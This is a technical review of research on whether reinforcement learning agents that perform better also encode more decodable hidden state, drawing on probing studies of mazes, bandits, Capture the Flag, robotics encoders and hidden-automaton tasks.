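Varying Mountain Hike is the best of the five tasks for testing the graded claim, because an agent must infer its orientation to reliably choose the action that leads uphill. Return on this task rises sharply as the information estimate increases from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. That 2-bit increase equals the information needed to identify one of four equally likely orientations, but the match may be a coincidence because the estimate covers both position and orientation.

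### How much memory does the maze require?

In the 50-step maze, every network that reached the maximal return had at least 5 bits of estimated information. The lowest estimate among the best agents was also about 5 bits in the 100-step maze, and 4.5 bits in the maze with random moves. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a minimum amount of information to be optimal. Their results support this only for the networks they trained, since the task itself requires far less information.

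Because the agent can see when it has reached the junction, an optimal rule is to store the cue, move right to the junction and turn in the direction of the cue. The memory holds one bit and never changes after the first step. The rule is still optimal when some moves are random, because moving right is the best action in every corridor cell.

An agent that followed this rule would score 1.28 bits on the researchers' measure if it visited all cells equally often. Of that, 0.28 bits would come from the current observation, which its memory state would also reflect at each step and which separates the first cell and the junction from the 49 cells between them. The best networks scored about 6.5 bits.

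If the junction had looked like the rest of the corridor, the agent would have had to count its steps or test the walls, with a penalty of 0.1 per test. Tracking its position would then have helped it collect more reward. This small change to the maze would make the 5-bit minimum much better evidence for the graded claim.

The surplus information probably comes from the training method. Q-learning trains the network to predict discounted return, which for an agent that knows the cue is expected to be 4 × 0.98^(50 − x) in cell x, rising from 1.49 in cell 1 to 3.92 in cell 49. A network that can't distinguish corridor cells has to output the same estimate in all of them.

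We can work out what such a network would learn. Let q be its estimate for moving right in the corridor, and suppose that training samples all 49 corridor cells equally often. From 48 of them, moving right leads to another corridor cell, worth q. From the last one it leads to the junction, worth 4. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

q = 0.98 × (48q + 4) / 49

The solution is q = 2. The estimate for moving left is about 1.96, because that move usually leads back to a corridor cell worth 2, one step later. Moving right still has the higher value, so the agent walks to the junction and earns the full return even though nearly all its estimates are wrong.

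However, its training loss is still well above zero, because the network outputs 2 in every cell while the target for moving right is 3.92 in cell 49 and 1.96 in the other 48. It can reduce the error by learning to recognise cell 49, which requires keeping some record of how far it has walked. Once it does, the target in cell 48 rises to 3.84, and the network can reduce its error further by recognising that cell too. This can continue backwards until the network distinguishes every cell. The network needs all 6.67 bits to output exact values, even though it needs only the cue to act optimally.

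This would also explain why information keeps changing after return has levelled off. Lambrechts and colleagues observed that a GRU's information about the maze continued to rise long after the agent had reached the optimal policy. Return depends only on which action has the highest estimate, whereas the loss depends on the estimates themselves, so training can keep improving the estimates when return can't rise any further. For the graded claim, this means agents of equal competence can differ widely in how much they encode.

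If the explanation is right, the surplus should shrink under a training method that doesn't learn values. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from policy-gradient and actor-critic methods because a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. That reasoning applies to networks that estimate values, including the critic in an actor-critic method, but it doesn't explain why a network that outputs only actions would keep track of its position. A poster by Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, lists the extension to other recurrent algorithms as an open question.

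*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that a recurrent policy needs to represent only the part of the belief on which the optimal action depends. It identifies this part with the gradient of the value function, which describes how expected return changes as the state changes. In the corridor, the gradient points towards the junction from every cell, so an agent could follow it without knowing how far it has walked.

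The 5-bit minimum also doesn't guarantee that a network has stored the cue, because position alone can supply up to 5.67 bits. The estimate of 6.5 bits is 0.83 bits more than position can supply, so if it is accurate, the best networks in the 50-step maze must have encoded most of the cue. A separate probe for the cue at each checkpoint would have tested the graded claim more directly.

### What training removes

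Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that don't affect the reward. Each starts at a random value and takes a random step at each time step, and the agent receives a noisy observation of it. They estimated the GRU's information about these irrelevant variables separately from its information about the original task's variables. In both the 50-step maze and Mountain Hike, information about the task's variables rose during training, while information about the irrelevant ones fell.

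This is the study's best evidence that the increase is related to the task. If training simply made the network record more of everything it observed, both quantities would have risen. But the result does not separate the information needed for control from the information needed to predict value. The study counts position in the corridor as relevant, even though the optimal policy ignores it.

The networks kept some of the irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the GRU still had more information about them than about the maze, because four random walks contain much more to encode. An agent's total information about its surroundings could therefore fall while its return rises, if the irrelevant information it loses exceeds the relevant information it gains.

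The other cells mostly behaved like the GRU, but there were exceptions in the maze. With four irrelevant variables, neither the LSTM nor the BRC came close to the optimal return. The LSTM ended with less relevant information than the more successful cells, and the BRC's relevant information did not rise at all. This fits the graded claim, but a general failure of training would produce the same pattern. The BRC also kept its irrelevant information when there was only one irrelevant variable, and Lambrechts and colleagues report no similar failure in that setting. Forgetting irrelevant information may therefore help an agent learn, but it may not be necessary for a good return.

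### Which comes first?

If a task requires certain information, the agent's memory must contain it by the time return rises, and may contain it much earlier. Information that appears in memory only after return has levelled off was not necessary for that return.

The clearest case of information coming first is in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020). They trained recurrent networks on families of tasks in which some hidden quantity changes from one episode to the next. In the two-armed bandit, for example, the agent chooses between two levers 20 times, and each lever pays out with an unknown probability. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode, so it has to use its memory state to learn which lever is better. These tasks are simple enough to compute the Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the highest expected return. In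 this bandit, that agent only has to remember the number of successes and failures on each lever.

Mikulik and colleagues tracked the networks' behaviour over many checkpoints. Ten training runs differed somewhat at first, then converged in a similar way on the optimal behaviour. The researchers examined the internal states of only the untrained and fully trained networks. They compressed the memory state to a few dimensions and trained a small nonlinear network to translate it into the statistics of the optimal agent. To make the comparison fair, they gave both networks the same sequences of pulls and payouts, which came from the trained agent.

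On the bandit tasks, the translation from the untrained network was often about as accurate as the one from the trained network. The researchers suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network sends almost every history to a different memory state, so the counts can be recovered from that state even though the network has not learned to count. Training greatly improved the agents' choices without a matching gain in what a nonlinear probe could recover, so the information was decodable well before return rose. A linear probe might still have found an improvement, because training can make information that is already present easier to read.

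The reservoir effect may also explain why irrelevant information could fall in the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues. An untrained recurrent network retains traces of all its inputs, including useless ones, which training can then remove.

Even the trained bandit agents kept more information than they needed. The network's states could be mapped to the optimal agent's states with nearly the same outputs, but the reverse mapping often failed. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network stores details that the optimal agent discards. Their example is a coin that lands heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads. The counts are identical, but the network may end in a different memory state after each. They see no incentive in training to remove such differences. This result is in some tension with the other study, where agents in the mazes and on the mountain lost irrelevant information.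 Memory size may partly explain the difference, since the bandit networks had layers of 256 units for episodes of 20 steps, while the other study used 32 units for much longer episodes.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that had no recurrent memory and received only a limited window of past steps. Short windows severely reduced performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored nearly all of it, while on others performance levelled off below that of the recurrent networks. The agents therefore needed information about the past, even though an untrained network already contained it.

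*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) probed much larger agents at several points in training. The agents played Capture the Flag, a team game in which players score by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, so the positions of other players and the flags were often hidden. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's teammate had the flag, and applied each to five moments from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. They trained a linear probe for each feature, using 4.5 million game situations.

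Facts about the agents' own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Facts about tagging opponents, which sends them back to their base, and about the teammate's situation became decodable later. Over the same period, the agents' Elo rating, which measures skill from results against other players, rose past that of strong human players. Across the 200 features as a whole, decodability therefore rose with performance.

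Some facts were decodable well before the end of this rise. After 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training, many neurons together already encoded features such as whether the teammate was holding the flag. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron indicated the same fact. Tactics were still changing then, and defence of the home base became most prominent late in training. Because a linear probe can combine many weak signals, its accuracy would not have risen much with the move to single neurons.

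These results are harder to relate to return than those from the mazes because agents in the population learned from internal rewards that changed during training, and weaker agents could be overwritten with copies of stronger ones. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was high early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. Knowledge about tagging appeared later than knowledge about the flag. This fits the idea that agents encode what their current rewards make useful, but it is equally possible that tagging is harder to learn.

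Hidden state was also easier to decode from a strong agent than from a weak one. The standard measure is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, which is 0.5 by chance. When asked whether both flags were away from their bases, the probe reached 0.91 for the full agent and 0.70 for a weaker one trained by self-play, or 0.82 and 0.40 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The full agent also had a more elaborate memory, however, so the gap may be due to architecture as well as skill.

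A more recent study used probes at much more closely spaced checkpoints, but not to decode hidden state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can see the whole board. They probed the agent's memory for its own future actions, such as the direction in which it would next push a box off a given square. They fitted new probes every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps.

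Most of the increase in probe scores came early in this period, with a slight further improvement over the rest of training. Bush and colleagues found that, across checkpoints, the scores correlated strongly with how many more puzzles the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. Decodable plans and the ability to benefit from extra thinking time therefore emerged together. This ability is not the same as return, since an agent that solves every puzzle immediately gains nothing from waiting. The probe's task also changes as the agent learns, because the labels come from the agent's own later moves. The future moves of an agent that wanders at random can't be predicted, so part of the rise in scores could come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular.

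Other training objectives can affect the timing too. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) decoded a foraging agent's future position with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They had trained the agent to predict its current position as well as to survive, so the position information did not come from reward alone. They compare decoding across arenas and training epochs, but this does not show whether decoding accuracy rises before or after return.

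More training can make a hidden variable easier to decode from one layer of a network and harder to decode from another. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of goal-seeking agents in a gridworld, without labels for their subgoals. Linear probes for the current subgoal improved from about 30 to 50 per cent accuracy around the middle layers, but near the output layer accuracy fell once training had passed 100,000 steps. The transformer was trained by prediction, so there was no return to compare with probe accuracy. Still, researchers who probe only the last layer could see accuracy fall in a network that still encodes the subgoal in other layers.

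## Do larger networks encode more of the hidden state?

Probes often recover more of the hidden state from larger networks, but there is little evidence that agents perform better as a result. Part of the gain arises because a wider layer gives the probe more inputs. In the cleanest experiment on width, networks with two memory units could predict reward accurately even though their activations gave a poor readout of the belief.

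"Scale" can mean four things here. Memory width is the number of activations a network carries from one step to the next. Parameter count includes all its weights, many of which may have nothing to do with memory. The amount of pretraining is how much data the network learned from before starting the task. Task size is how much hidden state there is to track, and for how long.

Very few studies vary the size of a reinforcement learning agent and measure both its return and how well the hidden state can be decoded from it. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the return of agents of several sizes trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Return stayed nearly flat with size on a simulated humanoid, and on a simulated running robot the larger agents sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Agents that also learned predictive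 representations did better at every size. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) measures decodability in five models of a multiplayer ball game, which range from 100 million to 5 billion parameters and share the same data and training recipe. The error of a linear probe for the ball's position fell with every increase in size. These models predict the game but don't play it, so they have no return.

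### Predicting reward with two units

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) varied the width of the memory and little else. They trained recurrent networks on tasks from earlier experiments with mice. In the main task, a liquid reward arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odour, except on 10 per cent of trials, when it never comes. The next odour follows a pause of random length. At each 200-millisecond step, the network observes an odour, a reward or nothing.

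The hidden state is one of 25 positions in this cycle, 14 for the time since the odour and 11 for the pause. After two seconds without a reward, the drop may be late or may not be coming, so the exact belief spreads over several positions.

The networks learned by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate V of future discounted reward to reduce the prediction error

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

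The networks do only the prediction part of reinforcement learning. They take no actions, and their outputs don't affect when odours and rewards arrive. The accuracy of their value estimates is therefore only analogous to an agent's competence.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks at each of six widths, from 2 to 100 units. They compared each network's prediction errors with those of a reference model that computes the exact belief and learns one value for each of the 25 positions. Networks with as few as two units matched the reference model's errors, but a linear readout of the belief and a probe for the true position both did clearly better on wider networks. At 50 units, the readout explained 67 per cent of the variance in the beliefs.

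Networks that predicted value with similar accuracy differed widely in how well probes could decode their beliefs, which is evidence against a simple form of the graded claim. They differed because value is one number per step, while the belief has 25. To predict value, a network only has to distinguish histories that lead to different future rewards.

However, the small networks score low partly because having few units limits how much variance a linear readout can explain. A linear readout of two units can vary in only two directions, whereas a belief over 25 states varies in 24. If all 25 states were equally common and the belief were always certain, such a readout could explain at most 2/24 of the variance, or about 8 per cent. A single unit whose activation rose steadily through the 25 states would identify the state exactly, but a linear readout of it could explain at most about 4 per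 cent.

The probe for the true position is less restricted, since two activations can arrange 25 states along a curve so that linear boundaries separate them. It also did worse on small networks. Hennig and colleagues added a little noise to every unit before fitting the probes, so the small networks may have lost the information, or they may have represented different positions too similarly to tell apart after the noise was added.

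### Why a wider layer helps the probe

Decoding also improved with width in untrained networks, where only the readouts were fitted to data. At 50 units, a readout from an untrained network explained 41 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, compared with 67 per cent for trained networks.

The cause is the reservoir effect that Mikulik and colleagues suspected in their bandit agents. Each unit of a random recurrent network mixes past observations differently, so an odour sets off a pattern of activity that changes from step to step. The probe estimates the hidden state with a weighted sum of these activations. More units provide more patterns to combine, which makes a close estimate more likely.

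An extra unit can raise probe accuracy without any learning. Take again two activations, a and b, that are each +1 or −1. They are equal if the cue was "up" and opposite if it was "down", so a linear probe on them fails. Now add a third unit, r, that outputs a + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum 2r − a − b − 1 equals +1 for "up" and −1 for "down", so a linear probe on all three units is perfect. A wide random layer is likely to contain a unit like r, even though it was never trained to detect the cue.

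Width also helps against noise. If 100 units carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise of one unit.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same width and architecture removes this advantage. Both should receive the same histories, and each should have its own probe. For the 50-unit networks, training raises the score from 0.41 to 0.67, a gain of 0.26. A larger network has learned more about the hidden state if this gain is larger, not just if its raw score is higher. The gain can be misleading near the top of the scale, because if the untrained network scores 0.90, training can add at most 0.10. Both scores should therefore be reported at every width.

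The choice of untrained network matters too, because a badly chosen one would make training look more important than it was. Hennig and colleagues varied the magnitude of the random recurrent weights, which controls how long an input keeps affecting the network's activity. Over a range of settings, random networks with only a trained readout predicted value nearly as well as fully trained networks, and beliefs could be decoded from their activations.

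One measure did separate trained from untrained networks at every width. The researchers gave a network an odour or a reward, then no further input, and counted the steps until its activity returned to its resting state. An exact belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, because a reward may arrive up to 14 steps after an odour, while the minimum pause after a reward is 10 steps. Every trained 50-unit network also took longer after an odour, whereas the best random networks took about 200 steps after either. Even the small trained networks took longer after an odour, so they had learned something about the task's timing that mostly did not show up in the belief readout.

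Trained networks also had distinctive dynamics in a second task, in which rewards came in blocks of five trials, either all small or all large. The odour was always the same, so the networks had to infer the block from past rewards. Their activity settled into a different state for each kind of block and stayed there through pauses as long as those in training.

Width alone doesn't determine how well a probe can decode the hidden state. *CORA* compares two memories with 571 and 512 activations, and probes for the target object were right 98.8 per cent of the time on the first but 80.2 per cent on the second. Control tasks, which fit the probe to arbitrary labels, are another way to check how much a larger probe can achieve on its own.

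### Larger encoders and more pretraining

Evidence on the effects of parameter count and pretraining comes mainly from robotics, where an encoder converts a camera image into activations and a separate policy uses them to choose movements. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretrained encoders in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They froze each encoder and fitted linear layers to predict the state of a simulated scene: the position, orientation, shape and material of each object, the robot's joint angles and gripper position, and the lighting. They rescaled the results for each variable so that the worst encoder scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged across variables.

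They then trained a policy on top of each frozen encoder and measured its success rate over 100 attempts per task. The policies learned by imitating 50 demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning. The four settings were 50 tabletop tasks in MetaWorld, 24 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, and, in SimplerEnv, six tasks for a Google robot and four for a WidowX arm. SimplerEnv is a simulator built to resemble real robot experiments.

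The table gives the linear correlation between success rate and the state score, then for two alternative predictors. One is the success of a policy trained on only five demonstrations per task. The other is how well the encoder supports segmentation, which means labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to.

| Setting | State score | Five demonstrations | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
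| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.04 |

Four other predictors, including accuracy on ImageNet photographs and depth estimation, had average correlations between −0.29 and −0.02. Dong and colleagues also measured ranking errors. For each encoder, they took the largest difference in success rate between it and any encoder that the predictor ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences over all encoders. The average was 3.5 percentage points for the state score and 6.8 for the five-demonstration policy. State scores from the simulated WidowX setting also correlated strongly with success on a physical robot arm, in a test with five encoders and two tasks.

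With only nine encoders, these correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.69 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.93. Most of the state is also visible in the image, so the study is more about perception than memory of things out of view.

It is also unclear whether the correlation arises because the tasks need the decoded facts. When the researchers restricted the score to the target objects and the gripper, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in MetaWorld and barely changed in RoboCasa. If control depended mainly on encoding what the task requires, the restricted score should have correlated more strongly. The full score may partly measure an encoder's general quality.

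Encoder size predicted little about performance. Six of the nine encoders have 86 million parameters, two have 12 million, and the image generator Stable Diffusion has about 860 million. Stable Diffusion was also trained on the most data, about 5 billion images, but its average success rate in MetaWorld was about 0.42, the lowest of the nine. A ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters, pretrained on 1.3 million images, reached 0.63.

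Two pairs of encoders allow closer comparisons in MetaWorld. The ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with seven times as many parameters were both trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. The larger network had a slightly lower state score (0.706 against 0.715) but a slightly higher success rate (0.650 against 0.629). CLIP has the same number of parameters as that vision transformer but was trained to match images to captions, using about 300 times as many images. Its state score (0.616) and success rate (0.562) were both lower. Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results of heavily pretrained encoders in MetaWorld to its cartoonish graphics, which look little like internet photographs.

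The ranking reversed when the encoders kept learning along with the policy. CLIP then succeeded in 76.5 per cent of attempts and the vision transformer in 68.3 per cent. More pretraining may therefore help a network learn about a new environment without improving what a probe can decode at the start.

*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier reinforcement learning study, directly compared networks of different sizes. The researchers pretrained encoders on recorded play from nine Atari games, without using the rewards. They fitted linear probes to predict whether the current frame brought a reward and which action an expert agent took. Then they froze the encoders and trained an agent on each game for 100,000 steps, with ten seeds per game.

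The reward probe and game score rank the nine pretraining setups in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. For the expert-action probe, the correlation was only 0.57 or 0.39, depending on how the researchers averaged the game scores. Neither probe tests for hidden state. The reward probe's strong correlation is also less surprising because predicting reward is close to what the agent has to learn anyway.

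Zhang and colleagues tested a medium and a large encoder for two of the pretraining recipes. Game scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play, and are averaged over the middle half of the runs. The probe scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of rewards the probe finds with the share of its reward predictions that are correct.

| Pretraining recipe | Encoder | Reward probe | Expert-action probe | Game score |
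|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prediction targets | Medium | 67.5 | 26.2 | 0.50 |
| Learned prediction targets | Large | 69.0 | 27.7 | 0.58 |
| Random prediction targets | Medium | 67.7 | 25.8 | 0.83 |
| Random prediction targets | Large | 70.3 | 26.7 | 0.96 |

Probe scores and return both rose with size, as the graded claim predicts, but the training recipe mattered more than size. Switching from learned to random targets raised the medium encoder's game score by 0.33, while its reward probe improved by only 0.2 points. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and untrained encoders of both sizes would be needed to tell how much of the probes' improvement came from learning.

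### Longer sequences and larger mazes

If larger networks encode more of the hidden state, they should perform better when there is more to track. Allchin tested this with Qwen2.5, a 2024 family of language models, in sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The hidden state was the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by 3, 5 or 7. Each new digit a changes the remainder from q to the remainder of 2q + a, so the model has to take every digit into account. Allchin disguised the digits as arbitrary words and left the rule out of the prompt. The models could not write out any reasoning, so they could not keep track of the remainder in text.

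Allchin fine-tuned small add-on weights to predict the remainder and measured recovery on new episodes as balanced accuracy. The table averages the results over the three divisors.

| Parameters | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 billion | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Individual recoveries ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 at 8 steps and from 0.13 to 0.25 at 24 steps. Tripling the sequence length therefore lowered recovery far more than a ninefold increase in model size raised it. Each result comes from a single run, and more fine-tuning might have raised recovery. Allchin calls the experiment a transfer check, not a scaling result. The experiment measures how well the models learned to report the state under direct supervision, not what they would encode to earn reward.

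*From Word to World* (2025) measures how well language models predict the next response of text-based environments. In partial contrast, it found that larger models improved steadily in environments with varied language and tools. Tracking a remainder requires a long chain of exact updates but hardly any knowledge, so the benefit of size seems to depend on what makes a task hard.

Pretraining can also decouple decodability from return, because a pretrained model may encode the state before it has received any reward. In Allchin's reinforcement learning runs with the 3-billion-parameter model on 8-step sequences, a linear probe for the remainder after division by 7 had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 before training, where chance was about 0.14. Five of the six runs came close to the best possible reward and then fell back. In one run, two checkpoints 15 updates apart reached 0.96 and 0.86 of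 the best possible reward, with probe accuracies of 1.00 and 0.46. In another, reward fell to 0.06 of the optimum while probe accuracy was still 0.78.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2023) introduces Memory Maze, the benchmark where the effect of task size on return is clearest. An agent with a first-person view walks through a random maze and earns 1 point each time it reaches the coloured object it has been told to find. To do this quickly, it must remember where the objects and walls are. The mazes range from 9×9 cells with three objects to 15×15 cells with six.

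The researchers trained two kinds of agent, IMPALA and Dreamer. IMPALA learns a policy and values directly, while Dreamer also learns a world model, a recurrent network that predicts future observations. For the probes, they trained the same kind of world model on recordings of a scripted explorer and decoded the wall layout from its memory state. They also trained a similar network directly on the wall layout to estimate what is achievable. In the table, the best achievable return is what a player who sees the whole map would get, and recovery is measured relative to a constant guess that is right about 80 per cent of the time.

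| Maze | IMPALA competence | Dreamer competence | Wall recovery, world model | Wall recovery, trained on walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 11×11 | 0.49 | 0.54 | – | – |
| 13×13 | 0.37 | 0.29 | – | – |
| 15×15 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Competence and recovery both fall steeply as the maze grows. A human player scored about 0.75 in all four sizes, so the larger mazes remained solvable. Even the network trained directly on the walls recovered less than half of the large layout, so part of the decline came from the difficulty of storing the map rather than a lack of reward for storing it. The agents date from 2022, and these limits may not apply to current ones.

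A correlation between probe accuracy and success pooled across mazes doesn't show that better agents encode more of the hidden state. A harder maze can lower both measures even if better agents within each maze encode no more than worse ones. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) found a correlation between probe scores and success across several environments and rejected it as an artefact of differences between the environments.

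Pasukonis and colleagues provide a fairer comparison within the 9×9 maze. They trained Dreamer and its world model either with the memory state reset at the start of every 48-step training segment or with it carried over from the previous segment. Carrying it over raised wall recovery from 0.43 to 0.69 and Dreamer's competence from 0.81 to 0.95, with network size and task unchanged. This supports the graded claim better than the trend across mazes does, although the probed model and the agent were separate networks trained on different data.

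Memory width did not seem to limit the agents' performance. IMPALA's memory had 256 units, and a larger one did not improve its return. Dreamer's had 2,048, chosen after tests of sizes up to 4,096, yet IMPALA did better in the two largest mazes. The researchers suggest that IMPALA stored only what the task required, while Dreamer's world model tried to store everything it observed.

The width of an untrained network didn't help much here either. The researchers used a four-layer probe, because a linear one performed poorly, and also gave it the agent's position. Even so, its accuracy on an untrained world model was barely above that of a constant guess. This is probably because an untrained network only has to hold traces of events for a few seconds in the odour task, whereas in the maze it would have to preserve what the agent saw hundreds of steps earlier.

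## Do successful and failed training runs differ in what can be decoded?

Agents that control well nearly always contain a decodable hidden state, and agents that control badly sometimes do too. Allchin's experiments, which measure return and probe accuracy on the same runs, show this pattern. It fits the theorems, which set a minimum on the information a good agent must contain but don't constrain bad agents. There is much less evidence about individual runs than about averages, because most studies publish mean scores over three to ten seeds and don't show which run had which probe score.

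### A hidden machine with a known optimum

Each of Allchin's tasks is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. An episode feeds the machine a sequence of symbols. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability p, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own and how many steps remain, but it never sees the machine's state. Its only reward comes at the end, 1 if the machine stops in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

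In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the machine's state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent wins if the final count is even. The agent sees every symbol, so with perfect memory it could always work out the state. A low probe score in this testbed therefore can't result from missing evidence.

Working backwards from the last step gives the best achievable success rate. Let V(q, r) be the probability of winning from state q with r steps left under the best play, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q after symbol a. V(q, 0) is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 if not. For longer horizons,

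V(q, r) = p × maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) × meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

With one step left in parity, the agent always wins if it controls that step and wins half the time if it doesn't, so V is 0.75 from either state. With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so V is again 0.75, and the same is true for every longer episode. Random play wins half the time, 67% of the optimal rate.

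An optimal parity agent can therefore ignore the count until the last step, when it needs the exact count. If it picks the right symbol on a fraction x of the final steps it controls, it wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5x, and its competence is (1 + 2x)/3. A competence of 0.80 requires x = 0.70. The right symbol is 0 after an even count and 1 after an odd one, so the state can be inferred from the agent's choice with the same accuracy. For an agent with a competence of 0.80, the best probe at those steps must therefore be right at least 70 per cent of the time.

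Allchin checks that the network can hold the state before attributing a low probe score to training. A GRU trained on random play, with the true states as labels, predicted the state with 1.00 accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those it had trained on. So if the same architecture scores low on the probe after training by reward, the cause is learning rather than a lack of capacity.

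### Two optimizers and a longer run

Allchin trained GRU agents with two policy-gradient methods. A2C, the weaker one, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than a learned estimate predicted. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, uses each batch of episodes several times and estimates more carefully which actions helped. Each method either credited every step with the full final reward or gave earlier steps a discounted share. The agents trained on parity and on mod_3, where the state is the remainder when a growing binary number is divided by 3. The table gives averages over five seeds.

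| Method | Parity competence | Parity probe gap | mod_3 competence | mod_3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |

Methods that trained more competent agents also had larger probe gaps. On mod_3, the four methods rank in the same order on both measures. On parity, PPO is the only method that clearly beats random play and the only one with probe accuracy clearly above chance. Changing the optimizer affected the probe gap much more than changing the credit rule did. Allchin fixed the design and decision rule in advance to test whether the chance-level probes under A2C came from a weak optimizer or from sparse reward itself. The result suggests that the weak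 optimizer was the cause.

The probe gaps for PPO are closer to their maximum than a comparison with random play suggests. A perfect probe for parity would have a gap of about 0.46 on random play. But an agent that makes the count even whenever it can will keep it even about 75 per cent of the time, so a perfect probe on its episodes would have a gap of only 0.25. Agents that Allchin also trained to predict the true state had gaps of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod_3, which are better comparisons than the random-play figures.

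Allchin then gave A2C five times as much training, with ten seeds. On mod_3, competence rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the state became decodable, with the probe gap rising from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, competence stayed at 0.67, the level of random play, and the probe gap stayed at 0.02.

Allchin's proposed explanation is that random symbols mask the effect of earlier choices on the reward. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An agent that hasn't yet learned to react to later symbols therefore gets useful feedback about a choice only when it also controls every step that follows. With ten steps to go, this happens in about one in 1,000 episodes. On mod_3, the influence of the earlier state roughly halves with each random symbol, so some of it survives for a few steps. Allchin presents this as a candidate mechanism, since an agent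 that does react to later symbols can escape the problem.

Parity also gives no reward for partial knowledge. An agent that tracks all but one random symbol can only guess whether the count is even. Training runs on such a task may either find the whole solution or stay at random play, in which case an average over seeds would not describe any of them. PPO's results on parity are consistent with this, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.80 ± 0.11 for competence and 0.20 ± 0.11 for the probe gap.

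The spread changes similarly when the machine has more states. Here Allchin trained PPO agents on remainders after division by k, again with five seeds. The last column compares their probe gap with that of agents also trained to predict the state.

| k | Competence | Probe gap | Share of the reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |
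| 5 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.31 |

For k = 2 and k = 3, all seeds end with nearly the same return and probe accuracy. From k = 5 upwards, the seeds diverge on both measures. The table gives the spread of each measure but doesn't pair the two values for each run, so it is consistent both with high-return runs being the ones with a decodable state and with the two measures varying independently.

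### High return without the state is rare

Allchin picked the tasks discussed so far. To test how general the pattern is, Allchin generated 153 new machines at random, with three to seven states and two or three symbols each, and kept only machines on which the best play beats random play by a clear margin. Allchin then did five PPO runs on each machine. Allchin calls the result a perception gap if average recovery is below 0.5, since the supervised check shows the network could represent the state, and a planning gap if recovery is at least 0.5 but competence is below 0.85.

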